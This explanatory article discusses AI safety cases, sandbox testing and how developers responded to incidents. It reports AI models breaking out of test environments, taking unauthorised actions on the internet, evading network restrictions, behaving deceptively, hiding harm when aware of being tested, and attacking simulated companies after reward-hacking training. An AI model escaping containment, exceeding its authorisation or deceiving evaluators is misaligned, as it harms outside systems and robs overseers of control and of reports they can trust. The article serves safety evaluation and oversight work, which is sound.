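OpenAI would like the whole industry to work in stages. A proposal by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, reported in December, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not say who would enforce the levels.

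### The safety case

By now the hospital has several kinds of evidence, each with its own conditions. A safety case brings them together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries that build dangerous machinery have long used them. The argument usually supports its conclusion without proving it, so the assumptions matter as much as the evidence. Part of the hospital's safety case might look like this:

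| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds €5,000 | Inspection of the bank's software | The agent has no other way to pay |
| The agent pays a forged invoice in at most 0.3% of quarters | 1,000 clean quarters in the replica | Real invoices resemble the simulated ones, and the agent treats both alike |
| The gloves never run out | A proof about the backup program | The hospital uses at most 20 boxes a day, and deliveries take at most seven days |
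| The clerk can cancel a wrong payment | Trial cancellations | Somebody looks at the payments every day |

If a delivery takes eight days, the hospital can immediately see which claim it has to withdraw. The replica supports only the second claim, which depends on the assumption that is hardest to check.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four categories, and sandbox evidence plays a different part in each. The first argument is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, which requires tests in which it tries hard to do so and fails. The second is that the system could cause one but control measures are strong enough to prevent it, and a sandbox may be one of those measures. The third is that the system is trustworthy despite its abilities. Evaluation awareness weakens this argument most, because the evidence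 for it is the system's good behaviour in tests. The fourth, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers, so it depends on how those advisers were tested.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way of doing so. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 29 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment inside or outside the company. Among other things, developers should:

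- review training tasks for flaws that reward cheating;
- measure how often a model recognises tests, and set a level at which the run may not continue;
- let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service it can reach, so that engineers can close the gaps;
- keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

According to IT之家, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident.

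OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines ask developers to list the remaining risks. The hospital's table has the same weakness, because it covers only the risks that someone listed.

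### What developers changed after the incidents

After Claude models reached real systems from a test environment that was accidentally connected to the internet, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and searched the records of recent ones. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox, but several in which models had used mistakes in the sandbox's settings, without harming outside systems.

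The company now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the sandbox connect only to the model itself by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to first let the model look for a way out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted area.

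Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the incidents, the claim that the models had no access was false, and Anthropic suspects that it led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. But instructions alone are not enough, and a closed connection is not enough in every test either. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

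OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly states that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A model at OpenAI now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During training, when the company knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and allows no live internet access. As the model gains more access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment. Their failures are useful evidence about the attacks today's models can find, but much weaker evidence about those a stronger successor could find.

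These measures delay research. After the July incident, OpenAI assessed each paused research task before letting it resume, and many Astra tasks were still waiting in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When a model in training got around the network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. That is fast compared with the hour that Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order to stop.

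### Whether sandbox results reduce risk

Supporters of sandbox testing can point to decisions that it changed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. Without those tests, customers might have been the first to discover this behaviour.

A sandbox also allows experiments that would be irresponsible anywhere else. To find out whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic then gave the model simulated tasks in which another language model wrote all the tool responses. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, with no risk to real ones. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models,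 did not misbehave to the same degree, which is good evidence that the flawed training caused the difference.

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic audited its models before the summer's incidents and admits that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a reason to expect more such surprises. It describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, so ordinary tests had made them look safer than they were.

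The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an evaluation gap between test results and later risk, which supports part of this criticism. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also warn that traditional test results may correlate poorly with behaviour in deployment, although their own simulations improved some forecasts.

The two sides disagree more about what people do with clean results than about the tests themselves. Suppose the hospital's clerk checks every order and misses 10% of the agent's mistakes. After a thousand clean quarters in the replica, the hospital has the clerk check only one order in twenty, and 95.5% of mistakes now get through. The agent is as reliable as before, but almost ten times as many of its mistakes reach the wards. That may be acceptable if the agent makes very few mistakes, and the clean quarters are some evidence that it does. But if the replica left out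 the situations in which the agent fails, the hospital would have been safer without the test, because the clerk would still be checking every order.
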